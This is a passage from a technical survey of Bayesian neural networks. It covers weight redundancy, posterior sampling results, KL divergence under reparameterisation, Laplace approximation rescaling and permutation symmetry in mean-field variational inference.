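where K with subscript ν is the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order ν; the two orders here are (M + 1)/2 and (M − 1)/2. For β = σ₀ = 1:

| Hidden units M | Variance of each weight | Covariance within a unit | Correlation within a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
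| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kobialka and colleagues state that the variance differs from σ₀² by a term of order 1/M², but the difference is of order 1/M. For β = 0, the variance is σ₀²(1 − 1/M). In either case, the variance tends to σ₀² as M grows.

With 100 hidden units, a plot of the posterior over any one or two weights would look almost identical to the prior, yet every posterior draw computes exactly the same line. The information about the slope is spread over 100 covariances of 0.01, which add up to 1. A mean-field Gaussian sets all covariances between weights to zero, so it cannot represent the information this way.

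The Dirichlet result describes the posterior close to the smallest-norm weights. Kobialka and colleagues call it plausible that a substantial share of the posterior lies there, but in the linear network with β = 1, M = 100 and σ₀ = 1, nearly all of it lies further out. The smallest possible squared length is 2 for any M, while the average squared length of a posterior draw is 198. The smallest-norm weights have the highest density, but there are far more weight settings further out.

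### Balance and prior conformity in ReLU networks

A related result holds for ReLU networks of any depth without biases, and does not require the posterior to be near the smallest norm. Let layer l have s_l weights, collected in the matrix W_l, and give all weights the prior variance σ₀². Kobialka and colleagues prove that

E‖W_l‖² / σ₀² − s_l

has the same value for every layer, where the expectation is over the posterior. The proof has three steps:

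1. Multiplying one layer by a factor slightly above 1 changes the output exactly as multiplying the next layer by that factor would. The negative log-likelihood therefore has the same derivative in both directions.
2. Integration by parts shows that the posterior expectation of ⟨W_l, ∇(−log p(w | D))⟩ is s_l.
3. That gradient is the gradient of the negative log-likelihood plus W_l/σ₀². The likelihood part is equal across layers by the first step, so the rest, E‖W_l‖²/σ₀² − s_l, must be equal too.

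Under the prior, the expected squared length of layer l is s_lσ₀². The theorem implies that the data can only change this value by the same amount in every layer. If σ₀ = 1 and the expected squared length of an 80-weight layer rises from 80 under the prior to 90 under the posterior, that of a 256-weight layer in the same network must rise from 256 to 266. The increase is 12.5% for the smaller layer and about 4% for the larger one.

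Kobialka and colleagues use the term prior conformity for the tendency of individual weights to look like draws from the prior. Their explanation for general networks is a local one. Let J contain the derivatives of the outputs on the training inputs with respect to the weights. Near a well-fitting weight setting, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior has the inverse covariance

JᵀΥ′J + I/σ₀²,

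where Υ′ depends on the noise in the data. If a direction v satisfies Jv = 0, the first term vanishes and the variance along v is σ₀², as in the prior. A wide network has many such directions, and a single weight usually has a component along many of them.

The argument does not distinguish redundancy from a lack of data, because J covers only the training inputs and a step along v may still change the function at other inputs.

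### What long sampling runs found

To check these predictions, Kobialka and colleagues ran far more Markov chains than earlier studies had:

| Data set | Network | Chains | Posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil (regression) | Four hidden layers of 16 units | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Ionosphere (classification) | Four hidden layers of 16 units | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Bike sharing (regression) | Four hidden layers of 16 units | 1,000 | 1 million |
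| Fashion-MNIST (images) | Small convolutional network | 1,000 | 1 million |

Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior. Weights in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much more concentrated. The authors attribute this partly to biases, which break the rescaling symmetry where data enter and leave the network. A much smaller network with three hidden units, sampled 8 million times on the airfoil data, instead showed the distinct, symmetric clusters expected from isolated copies.

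The data still affected the posterior, even though the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior. On the airfoil data, the covariance matrix of the sampled weights had a complicated structure even in the larger of two networks, as the linear example would suggest. The log probability of the test targets largely levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains and rose only slowly from there to 10,000.

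Sampling also predicted better than a mean-field Gaussian. On the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, ten chains on a network of 76,106 parameters reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for mean-field variational inference and 82.2% for an ensemble of ten normally trained networks. The comparison does not show how much of mean-field's lower accuracy comes from redundancy, because the approximation also ignores correlations between weights that affect the function the network computes.

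### Fragmented or connected

Researchers have often treated redundancy as an obstacle to sampling because it multiplies the modes that a chain would have to visit. Wiese and colleagues argued in 2023 that only modes with different functions matter. They sampled a network with three tanh units and mapped all samples into one region by undoing sign flips and permutations. This left a single mode on one synthetic data set and three modes with visibly different functions on another. Removing the copies therefore does not always leave a posterior that one Gaussian can fit.

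They also calculated an upper bound on how many independent chains are needed to find every distinct mode. For three modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, the bound is 1,274 chains for 99% confidence. The bound is loose, because 56 chains would miss the rarest mode less than 1% of the time. Both numbers are far smaller than the 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent copies in the larger network they tested, which had three hidden layers of 16 units.

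Two years earlier, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, had found signs of connection in much larger networks. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves through weight space, on 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run alone took as much computation as 60 million passes over the data in ordinary training. They based the length of each move on the prior's standard deviation, reasoning that the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior in large networks.

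Izmailov and colleagues' main diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of samples pooled across chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means one chain covers about as much as several. For predictions, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. For the weights, most values were also small, but some were very large. They concluded that a single chain can move through a connected region containing many different functions, although different chains do not cover the same weights. One would expect this pattern if chains stay near different copies of the same functions.

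Rügamer checked directly for movement between copies by tracking each unit's identity along each chain. The expected number of switches stayed below one per chain, including in models with spare units. He also gives a theorem that a chain almost surely never switches, but it requires an update rule that treats permuted weights identically. This is a restrictive assumption, since a sampler that adds independent noise to each weight satisfies it only on average. If the theorem applied to every sampler, it would contradict the guarantee that Markov chain Monte Carlo eventually covers the whole posterior. A more likely reason that switches are rare is that the paths between copies have little probability.

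A fragmented posterior could produce the smooth, gap-free distributions of pooled weights that Kobialka and colleagues take as a sign that the posterior of an over-parameterised network is a connected surface. In Rügamer's mixture of point masses, which is as fragmented as a posterior can be, the distribution of one weight consists of the corresponding weights of all M true units, so with a thousand units it would look smooth too. The levelling-off of predictive performance is also compatible with either a connected or a fragmented posterior, because it shows only that a few chains find most of the useful functions, at least among those reachable from trained starting points.

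Mathematically, one spare ReLU unit is enough to connect copies that would otherwise be separate, but in the sampling runs a chain did not need to cross between copies to predict well. A variational approximation would therefore only need to fit the neighbourhood of one copy if that neighbourhood contained the important functions. In an over-parameterised network, however, the neighbourhood is a wide, curved set with many weak correlations, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot match.

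## When the KL divergence depends on the parameterisation and when it does not

Variational inference uses a KL divergence between weight distributions to measure the mismatch between a mean-field Gaussian and the posterior. Some papers describe this divergence as dependent on the parameterisation and others as invariant. Both can be right, because "reparameterisation" refers to two different operations. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes them. A change of variables describes the same networks in new coordinates, for example by recording the logarithm of a positive weight. A weight symmetry keeps the coordinates but moves to different weights that give the same function, for example by replacing the weights (3, 2) in 2 ReLU(3x) with (6, 1).

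### One-to-one changes of variables

Let ψ = φ(w), where φ is one-to-one and smooth in both directions, and let J(w) be the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to w. The density of a distribution in the new coordinates is its old density divided by |det J(w)|, which accounts for how much φ stretches volume near w. The approximation q and the prior p acquire the same factor, so it cancels in their log ratio:

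log q_ψ(ψ) − log p_ψ(ψ) = log q(w) − log p(w)

The KL divergence is the expectation of this log ratio over networks drawn from q, and the change of variables does not alter which networks q produces. The KL divergence is therefore the same in both coordinate systems, and so is the ELBO, since the likelihood of a network does not depend on the coordinates used for its weights. This argument does not require different weights to give different functions, so it also holds for redundant networks.

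Unlike the KL divergence between two distributions, the mode of a single density can change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Suppose a positive weight w has density e^(−w), which is highest at w = 0. The density of u = log w is exp(u − eᵘ), which is highest at u = 0, or w = 1. The most probable weight setting therefore depends on the coordinates, even though the distribution is the same. Kristiadi and colleagues restore invariance by giving weight space a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and volumes, and transforming it along with the density. This works for any metric, so invariance alone gives no reason to prefer one metric, or its corresponding mode, over another.

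The cancellation requires the same transformation of both distributions. In the earlier two-weight ReLU example, dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten raised the KL divergence from 4.6 to 54.1 nats, because only the approximation moved. If the prior moves too, its standard deviations become 0.1 and 10, and the divergence is 4.6 nats again. Write Tq for the distribution of T(w) when w comes from q. Then every smooth weight symmetry T satisfies

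KL(Tq ‖ Tp) = KL(q ‖ p).

If T leaves the prior p unchanged, so that Tp = p, then KL(Tq ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p). Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, permuting hidden units or flipping the signs of tanh units therefore does not change an approximation's KL divergence from the prior, but rescaling ReLU units generally does.

### What the coordinates do change

Practitioners choose a family of approximations and a prior by writing formulas in particular coordinates, rather than starting with a fixed pair of distributions. The same formulas in other coordinates describe different distributions.

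Rotating the coordinates does not change the KL divergence between any two given distributions, but it can change which distributions the mean-field family contains. For the earlier Gaussian target, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field Gaussian in w₁ and w₂ has a KL divergence of 0.83 nats to the target. In the rotated coordinates (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, the target has variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and no correlation, so a mean-field Gaussian in those coordinates matches it exactly.

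A rotation leaves an isotropic Gaussian prior unchanged, but most changes of variables do not. Suppose ψ = w/2 and the prior on w is N(0, ¼). The correct prior on ψ is then N(0, 1/16). A practitioner who uses N(0, ¼) for ψ instead in effect gives w the prior N(0, 1). An approximation with w ~ N(0, ¼) has zero KL divergence from the original prior on w, but 0.32 nats per weight from N(0, 1). Kristiadi and colleagues use an example with the same scaling factor to argue that two common conventions for scaling wide networks, the standard and "neural tangent kernel" parameterisations, are different models with different priors, although calling them parameterisations suggests that they describe the same model.

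Programs also change the coordinates of the variational parameters, for example by storing log σᵢ instead of σᵢ so that the standard deviation stays positive. This leaves the weights, the variational family and the ELBO of each distribution unchanged. It can change the path of gradient descent, because a step of a given size in log σᵢ changes σᵢ by a different amount.

Exact Bayesian inference follows the same rule as the KL divergence. If the practitioner transforms the prior correctly, the posterior is the old one in new coordinates and every prediction stays the same. Reusing the old prior's formula in the new coordinates gives the model a different prior, and its predictions will generally differ.

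### Many-to-one maps and the data processing inequality

The map from weights to functions is not a change of coordinates, because it sends a whole equivalence class to one function. Call this map g, and let q_F and p_F be the distributions on functions that q and p induce. The data processing inequality implies

KL(q_F ‖ p_F) ≤ KL(q ‖ p).

Processing two random variables in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. For example, if q and p differ only in how they spread probability among weights that give the same function, an observer may be able to distinguish them from the weights but not from the functions alone.

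In Proposition 3, Burt and colleagues apply the inequality to Bayesian models whose approximation and prior use the same map g, which for neural networks means the same architecture. They also show that the two sides are equal if g is injective, meaning that different weights always give different functions. One can then recover the weights from the function, and applying the inequality to this recovery step gives KL(q ‖ p) ≤ KL(q_F ‖ p_F). Both inequalities can hold only if the divergences are equal. Burt and colleagues also prove the proposition for all f-divergences, a broad family of measures of difference between distributions that includes the KL divergence.

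If the weight-space divergence is finite, the function-space divergence is therefore finite too, as Rudner and colleagues point out in support of their function-space method. This holds only when the two distributions share an architecture. Otherwise, the function-space divergence can be infinite.

An injective map leaves the KL divergence unchanged, but so do some maps that are not injective. *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives an example with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both symmetric about zero. Taking the absolute value of a draw discards its sign, but the divergence stays the same because either sign has probability one half given the absolute value under both distributions. For a standard Gaussian and a Laplace distribution of scale 1, the divergence is 0.07 nats before and after. A many-to-one map reduces the divergence only if the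 discarded information, given the map's output, is distributed differently under the two distributions.

A one-to-one change of variables leaves the weight-space ELBO unchanged, even when g is not injective, provided that it is applied to both the approximation and the prior. This clarifies the earlier remark by Burt and colleagues that the weight-space ELBO depends on the parameterisation unless g is injective. The dependence appears when two models represent the same functions through different maps, perhaps with more redundant weights in one, or when two approximations within one model divide probability differently among equivalent weights.

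### The within-class KL

The size of the loss in the data processing inequality follows from the chain rule for the KL divergence. Drawing w from q is equivalent to drawing a function f from q_F and then drawing w from q(w | f), the distribution of the weights given that they compute f. The same is true of the prior. The log ratio therefore splits into two parts:

log [q(w) / p(w)] = log [q_F(f) / p_F(f)] + log [q(w | f) / p(w | f)]

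Taking the expectation under q gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q_F ‖ p_F) + E_{f~q_F}[KL(q(w | f) ‖ p(w | f))].

The last term, the within-class KL, measures how differently q and the prior spread probability within each equivalence class, averaged over the functions that q produces. It is never negative, which proves the data processing inequality. It is zero exactly when q and the prior have the same conditional distribution within almost every class that q reaches, which is the equality condition in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes.

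In the two-weight ReLU example, both approximations induce the same distribution on functions, so the 49.5-nat difference between their weight-space divergences is entirely within-class KL. Their shared function-space divergence cannot exceed 4.6 nats, the smaller of the two weight-space divergences. More than nine tenths of the second approximation's 54.1 nats therefore comes from how it distributes probability within the equivalence classes.

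The same decomposition applies to the divergence from the posterior, which variational inference is trying to reduce. Data leave the proportions within an equivalence class as the prior set them, so p(w | f, D) = p(w | f), and

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = KL(q_F ‖ p_F(f | D)) + E_{f~q_F}[KL(q(w | f) ‖ p(w | f))].

The within-class KL is identical in the two decompositions. The first term on the right measures the error in the distribution on functions, which determines the predictions. The second term does not affect predictions once q is fixed, but the optimiser minimises the sum, so this term can still influence which q is chosen.

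For any distribution q_F on functions that has a density ratio to p_F, one can make the second term vanish by choosing

q\*(w) = p(w) · q_F(f) / p_F(f), where f = f(·; w).

This distribution reweights whole equivalence classes but keeps the prior's proportions within each class. The function-space divergence is therefore the smallest weight-space divergence among all weight distributions that induce the same distribution on functions.

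The exact posterior has this form, with a ratio equal to the likelihood of f divided by the evidence. The within-class KL is therefore zero under exact inference, however redundant the weights are. If the variational family contained every weight distribution, minimising the divergence in weight space or in function space would give the same posterior on functions. Redundancy is a problem only when the family is restricted and does not contain q\*, as with the mean-field Gaussians.

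For a restricted family, the chain rule turns the objective into

weight-space ELBO = function-space ELBO − within-class KL.

The function-space ELBO here is the expected log-likelihood minus KL(q_F ‖ p_F). Burt and colleagues note that it is a tighter bound on the log evidence than the weight-space ELBO. A tighter bound does not by itself improve predictions, because a fixed q makes the same predictions whichever bound is used to evaluate it. The two objectives rank candidates identically if the within-class KL is the same for every q in the variational family, but if it is larger for candidates that fit the data well, the weight-space objective pushes the optimiser towards worse functions.

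### One slope written with one weight or two

A linear model shows the effect in a few lines. The model is f(x) = βx with the prior β ~ N(0, 1). One can use β itself as the only weight, or one can write

β = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, with w₁ and w₂ independent and N(0, 1).

The sum of two independent standard Gaussians has variance 2, so dividing by √2 gives β variance 1 again. Both models therefore have the same prior on functions. The second model is non-identifiable, because adding any number to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ leaves β unchanged.

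Suppose the approximation gives β the distribution N(0, 0.1). In the model with one weight, the divergence from the prior is

½(0.1 − 1 − log 0.1) = 0.70 nats.

A mean-field Gaussian in the second model can produce the same distribution of β by giving each weight mean zero and variance 0.1. Each weight then contributes 0.70 nats to the divergence, which doubles to 1.40 nats even though the predictions are identical.

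To find the source of the extra 0.70 nats, rotate the coordinates to β and δ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The function depends only on β, so δ records the position within an equivalence class. Under the prior δ is N(0, 1), independent of β, while under the mean-field approximation it is N(0, 0.1). This narrowing of δ is the within-class KL, and it costs as much as learning the slope. (If K weights shared the slope in this way, the surplus would be K − 1 times 0.70 nats.)

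| Distribution of β and δ | Variance of each weight | Correlation of w₁ and w₂ | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| β ~ N(0, 0.1), δ ~ N(0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 nats |
| β ~ N(0, 0.1), δ ~ N(0, 1) | 0.55 | −0.82 | 0.70 nats |

The second row is q\*, which leaves δ at its prior. It achieves the function-space minimum, but it is not a mean-field Gaussian in w₁ and w₂, because the weights must move in opposite directions to keep their sum nearly fixed. Rotating the coordinates to β and δ makes q\* a mean-field Gaussian. The rotation leaves both numbers in the last column unchanged, as any one-to-one change of variables would.

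Exact inference produces the second row in any coordinates. Suppose the data are one observation of the slope with value 0 and noise variance 1/9. The posterior of β is then N(0, 0.1) in both models, and δ stays at N(0, 1) because the data contain no information about it. Both models have the same evidence and predictions. The mean-field approximation in the first row also gives the exact predictions here, although its ELBO is 0.70 nats below the log evidence.

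Maximising the ELBO would move away from this perfect fit. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight, and therefore the slope, a variance of 0.18 instead of 0.10. This makes the distribution of the slope less accurate but widens the distribution of δ, and the total shortfall falls to 0.55 nats.

### Curvature at a single point

Other Bayesian methods depend on the parameterisation more directly, because they use the density or the curvature at one weight setting. The most common, the Laplace approximation, places a Gaussian with inverse covariance C + λI at a trained weight setting ŵ, ideally one that maximises the posterior density. Here C is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at ŵ, usually approximated, and λ = 1/σ₀² is the prior precision. The Laplace approximation is not a variational method, but papers often mix arguments about the two.

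Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with non-zero curvature can be rescaled to equivalent weight settings with arbitrarily large curvature. This is because a rescaling that multiplies the weights by the diagonal matrix A changes the curvature matrix of the loss from C to A⁻¹CA⁻¹. They were challenging the hypothesis that flat minima, where the loss changes slowly, generalise better than sharp ones. They suspected that the confusion began with Hinton and van Camp's description-length argument, which rests on a KL divergence that, unlike flatness, is invariant to a change of parameters.

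They also proved that every such minimum with non-zero weights in both layers lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss is nearly constant, so volume cannot be used to rank minima either. A proper prior avoids this problem because it gives every region a probability of at most one.

Pal and Rai work out the consequences for the Laplace approximation when the practitioner chooses λ by maximising the approximate log evidence. For a network with P weights, this is

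log p(D | ŵ) − ½ log det(C + λI) + (P/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖².

Rescaling preserves the first term. It changes the length ‖ŵ‖, and it changes C while λI stays fixed. Their smallest example is c · ReLU(ax) with a and c positive, positive inputs xₙ, and Gaussian noise of variance σ_y². Let κ = Σₙ xₙ² / σ_y² measure the strength of the data and let r = a² + c² be the squared length of the weights. The curvature matrix then has eigenvalues κr and 0, and the best prior precision is

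λ\* = ½ (−κr + √(κ²r² + 4κ)).

The function depends only on the product ac, but λ\* depends on r. With a single observation at x = 1 and noise variance 1, so that κ = 1, three descriptions of the function ReLU(x) give:

| Weights (a, c) | Squared length r | Chosen precision λ\* | Log evidence relative to the first row | Variance of the linearised prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.83 |
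| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.22 | −0.68 nats | 0.95 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.01 | −3.81 nats | 1.00 |

The differences in predictive variance shrink as data accumulate. With κ = 100 the variance is close to 0.01 in every row, while the log evidence still differs by 3.9 nats between the first row and the last.

Exact inference gives no such table, because it integrates over all values of a and c instead of selecting a point in the equivalence class. For each λ it therefore gives one evidence and one predictive distribution. In variational inference, the ELBO also changes when only the approximation is rescaled, but optimising the ELBO determines the position, whereas the Laplace approximation uses the position that training reached. A rescaled starting point affects the variational solution only if the optimiser stops early or settles in a different local optimum.

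### How much this matters for trained networks

To measure the effect in a real network, Pal and Rai trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They made 20 rescaled copies, drawing the logarithm of each unit's scaling factor from a standard Gaussian, and fitted a Laplace approximation to each. The copies had the same outputs to numerical precision, but the prior precisions chosen for them varied by a factor of 4.1, their log evidence by about 35,000 nats, and the predicted probability of a class by up to 0.26. Accuracy stayed near 87%.

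Rescaling could also reverse a comparison between models. On CIFAR-10, the corrected evidence described below was higher for a network of width 64 than for one of width 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the wider network mildly and the narrower one strongly, the standard evidence was higher for the wider network in all 400 comparisons. When they rescaled both equally, the ranking almost never changed.

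These tests show what can go wrong, but they use artificial rescalings. Among the equivalent settings in the table above, only (1, 1) maximises the posterior density, because an isotropic prior favours balanced weights. Training with weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights, therefore tends to reduce the ambiguity. Consistent with this, when the Fashion-MNIST network was retrained from scratch, the log of the chosen precision varied with a standard deviation of only 0.016, compared with 0.356 under the artificial rescalings. Pal and Rai reply that relying on the optimiser to balance the weights is fragile, and their experiment with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 supports this without artificial rescaling. Their correction reduced the average negative log probability of the test labels from 0.877 to 0.734 at essentially the same accuracy.

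The correction, γ-canonicalisation, moves each network to a standard position in its equivalence class before fitting the Laplace approximation. Let s be the length of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias, and t the length of its outgoing weights. The algorithm rescales the units repeatedly until each satisfies

s^(1−γ) = t^γ.

At γ = 0 every s equals 1, at γ = ½ the two lengths are equal, and at γ = 1 every t equals 1. Rescaled copies of one network end at the same position, so they have the same evidence, precision and predictive uncertainty. In the original coordinates, the procedure is equivalent to replacing the prior precision λI with a matrix Λ that becomes A⁻¹ΛA⁻¹ under a rescaling. The prior then transforms with the approximation, as the invariance rule for one-to-one maps requires.

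Invariance does not determine which standard position is right. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the log evidence ranged from about −47,000 at γ = 0.25 to −59,400 at γ = 1, although the function was the same. Pal and Rai choose γ by maximising the evidence, which makes it part of the prior. This prior also depends on the trained weights, and hence on the data, so it is not strictly a Bayesian prior. The method does not apply to whole networks with normalisation layers. For residual networks, they applied it only to the last layer, where it made almost no difference to predictions from the weights that training had produced.

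A change of variables can also make the Laplace evidence wrong. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and then rewrote its weights with WeightNorm, which stores each weight vector's length and direction separately. The fit to the data stayed at −143.4, but a naive calculation of the log evidence fell from −212.7 to −227.1. It fell because WeightNorm adds a parameter without adding a degree of freedom, and because the determinant of the curvature matrix depends on the coordinates. Transforming the whole Gaussian integral, including its volume element, removes the discrepancy. This discrepancy comes from an error in the calculation, whereas Pal and Rai's persists even when every step of the standard calculation is correct.

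### Gaussians on curved equivalence classes

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, link this dependence on the parameterisation to underfitting. Curvature varies within an equivalence class, so the class has no unique Laplace covariance. They believe this departs from the true posterior, which they say should assign the same density to a function however it is parameterised.

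That description does not hold for the usual Gaussian prior, under which the exact posterior density varies along a ReLU rescaling in proportion to the prior density, as in the earlier example with weights (3, 2) and (6, 1). Exact inference assigns a single probability to each set of functions. An approximation may therefore have different densities at equivalent weights and still be exactly right. The appropriate test is whether its distribution within each equivalence class matches the prior's, which the within-class KL measures. Roy and colleagues consider integrating the approximation over each class, which would give the distribution on functions directly, but judge this impractical.

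Their explanation of underfitting does not depend on the claim about densities. Like the local Gaussian approximation described earlier, the Laplace approximation keeps the full prior variance in every direction v with Jv = 0, where J contains the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. However, an equivalence class is generally curved, so a straight step along v soon leaves it. In w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) with σ₀ = 1, take the weights (1, 1) and the direction (1, −1)/√2. A step of one prior standard deviation leads to (1.71, 0.29), where the slope is 0.5 instead of 1. More data would not shorten the step, because the usual approximation to the curvature is zero in this direction.

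The linearised Laplace approximation keeps the same Gaussian on the weights but replaces the network by its first-order expansion around ŵ. A step along v then has no effect on the training outputs, so the extra approximation removes the damage. Roy and colleagues also propose a sampler, Laplace diffusion, which takes many small steps, recomputes J as it goes, and moves only in directions that change the training outputs. Their experiments in 2024 used networks of 44,000 parameters for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 270,000 for CIFAR-10:

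| Method | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace samples run through the original network | 14.6% | 71.7% |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 86.3% |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 90.5% |

Both methods use the same Gaussian, so the gap between the first two rows is strong evidence that straight steps in these directions damage the fit. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues used a tighter prior there, which they needed to get meaningful samples from the first method.

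The work of Roy and colleagues is weaker evidence about non-identifiability in the strict sense. They call two weight settings equivalent if a smooth path joins them along which the predictions on a chosen set of inputs, here the training inputs, stay the same. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) builds its partition of weight space on the same kind of path. This definition leaves out permuted copies that no such path connects, and it includes weights that agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere. When Roy and colleagues added training data, the underfitting became less severe. That supports their account of the flat directions, but extra data can only remove flat directions in which the function changes at some input, so the exact weight symmetries remain however large the data set is.

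## Permutation symmetry: what it costs and when it changes the answer

Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the exact posterior contains a copy of every mode for each ordering of the hidden units, but a mean-field Gaussian has only one mode. Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues (2021), in *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, suggested that this mismatch is the main reason variational networks underfit. They argued that the ELBO is a tighter bound when the copies overlap, which happens when the hidden units have similar weights, for example when all weights are centred on zero. Maximising the ELBO would then favour networks whose units all do the same thing. Gelberg and colleagues (2024) made the related claim that a one-mode approximation can settle between nearby copies, where the weights may compute a worse function.

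*Symmetrized Variational Inference* (Moore, 2016) had described the same effect in matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying the user's traits by the item's. In the smallest case, a rating is the product uv plus noise. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the product unchanged, so the posterior has two equal modes. For an observed rating of 1.5, the mean-field Gaussian settled at the origin, between the modes, where it predicts an average rating of zero. In a version with two traits each and an observed rating of 2, exact inference predicts 1.30 and the mean-field Gaussian predicts 0.44. Averaging the approximation over the symmetries raised its prediction to 1.38. Rotating both sets of traits together also leaves the product unchanged, so the example does not isolate the effect of permutations, but it shows that redundancy can change predictions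 a lot.

### When one Gaussian settles between two modes

Gelberg and colleagues repeated the two-Gaussian experiment described earlier with component standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The fitted Gaussian switched from the midpoint to one component at distances of about 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each is about 5 standard deviations, so only the ratio of distance to spread matters. The two solutions have equal KL divergence at a slightly larger distance, about 5.6 standard deviations. Between 5 and 5.6 standard deviations, the optimiser probably stayed on one component because it had started there.

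The Gaussian in this experiment had a full covariance matrix, so it could stretch along the line between the modes and stay narrow in all other directions. A mean-field Gaussian can stretch only along the coordinate axes. Swapping two hidden units always changes at least two coordinates, so the line between the copies is never parallel to an axis. To cover both copies, a mean-field Gaussian must widen in every coordinate in which they differ, which makes the midpoint a worse fit. If the modes differ equally in two coordinates, a numerical calculation shows that the best mean-field Gaussian moves away from the midpoint once the modes are about 3.7 standard deviations apart. If they differ equally in very many coordinates, it does so at about 2.9. Mean-field networks should therefore interpolate between modes less readily than the experiment suggests.

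Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved a more general result for all distributions with independent coordinates, Gaussian or not. Suppose that hidden units A and B each have one incoming weight, and that the posterior places (A, B) near (3, 1) or (1, 3). An approximation with independent weights that covered both modes would also produce (3, 3) and (1, 1), where the posterior has almost no probability. If the posterior has zero probability there, covering both modes makes the KL divergence infinite. The optimum then covers a single mode and is the same as a fit to that mode alone, because including the other mode in the posterior only adds a constant, log 2, to the divergence.

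Sheng and colleagues extended the result to components with overlapping tails and to more than two components, but the conditions quickly become stricter as the number of components grows. With three hidden units, which have six orderings, the theorem applies only if each component has at most about one part in 100,000 of its probability on the wrong side of a dividing line. With four units and 24 orderings, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. The theorem explains why mean-field approximations fit one copy, but it does not guarantee that they do so in wide layers.

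### What symmetry forces on a unique optimum

*Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) shows what a target's symmetry implies for its best variational approximation. The argument assumes that a group of transformations leaves the posterior unchanged, and that the variational family contains the transformed version of each of its members. Mean-field Gaussians satisfy the condition on the family for permutations and sign flips.

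1. Transforming both the approximation and the posterior leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged.
2. The posterior is its own transformed version, so transforming a best approximation gives another best approximation.
3. If there is only one best approximation, it must therefore equal all its transformed versions.

If the best mean-field Gaussian were unique, it would give every unit in a hidden layer the same distribution of weights. In a tanh network, sign flips would also force the mean of every weight into or out of a hidden unit to be zero. The average output would then be the same for every input, whatever the training data. So if a mean-field approximation of a tanh network gives an average prediction that depends on the input, it must have equally good copies elsewhere in weight space.

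Marks and colleagues present the result as a guarantee that a unique optimum matches the target in every statistic that symmetry fully determines, such as the mean of a distribution symmetric about a point. In a redundant network, matching these statistics is harmful. The exact posterior of a tanh network has zero means, and an approximation that reproduces them is the midpoint solution that worried Kurle and colleagues.

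The theorem does not determine whether the optimum is unique. Marks and colleagues give an example of both cases, in which the target lies on the surface of a sphere and is symmetric about an axis. Up to a critical value of one parameter, the best approximation is unique and points along the axis. Above it, the best approximations point away from the axis and form a circle around it. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2024) reports similar behaviour in the two-Gaussian problem, where the midpoint minimises the KL divergence when the components are close together but is a local maximum when they are far apart.

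### How close the nearest copy is

Gelberg and colleagues proved a theorem about the distance between copies. For a network with one hidden layer, P weights and biases, and |G| orderings of its units, at least one reordering g other than the original order satisfies

‖w − gw‖ ≤ (2P / log|G|) ‖w‖.

The proof compares volumes. If all the copies were further apart than this bound, balls placed around them would not touch. Reordering preserves the length of w, so the balls would all have to fit inside one larger ball around the origin, but their combined volume would exceed that ball's volume. For fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, the bound relative to ‖w‖ shrinks like 1/log(width). Gelberg and colleagues conclude that wide networks have relatively close copies, which should make interpolation worse.

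The bound is too loose to show this for real networks. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change ‖w‖, so the distance is at most 2‖w‖. For a network with 784 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs, the theorem gives a bound of about 640‖w‖, which would fall below 2‖w‖ only with roughly 10³⁴⁶ hidden units.

A simpler argument gives a useful bound. Let uᵢ contain all the incoming and outgoing weights and the bias of hidden unit i. Swapping units i and j moves w by √2 ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖. Averaging the squared distance over all pairs of d units shows that at least one swap satisfies

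‖w − gw‖ ≤ 2‖w‖ / √(d − 1).

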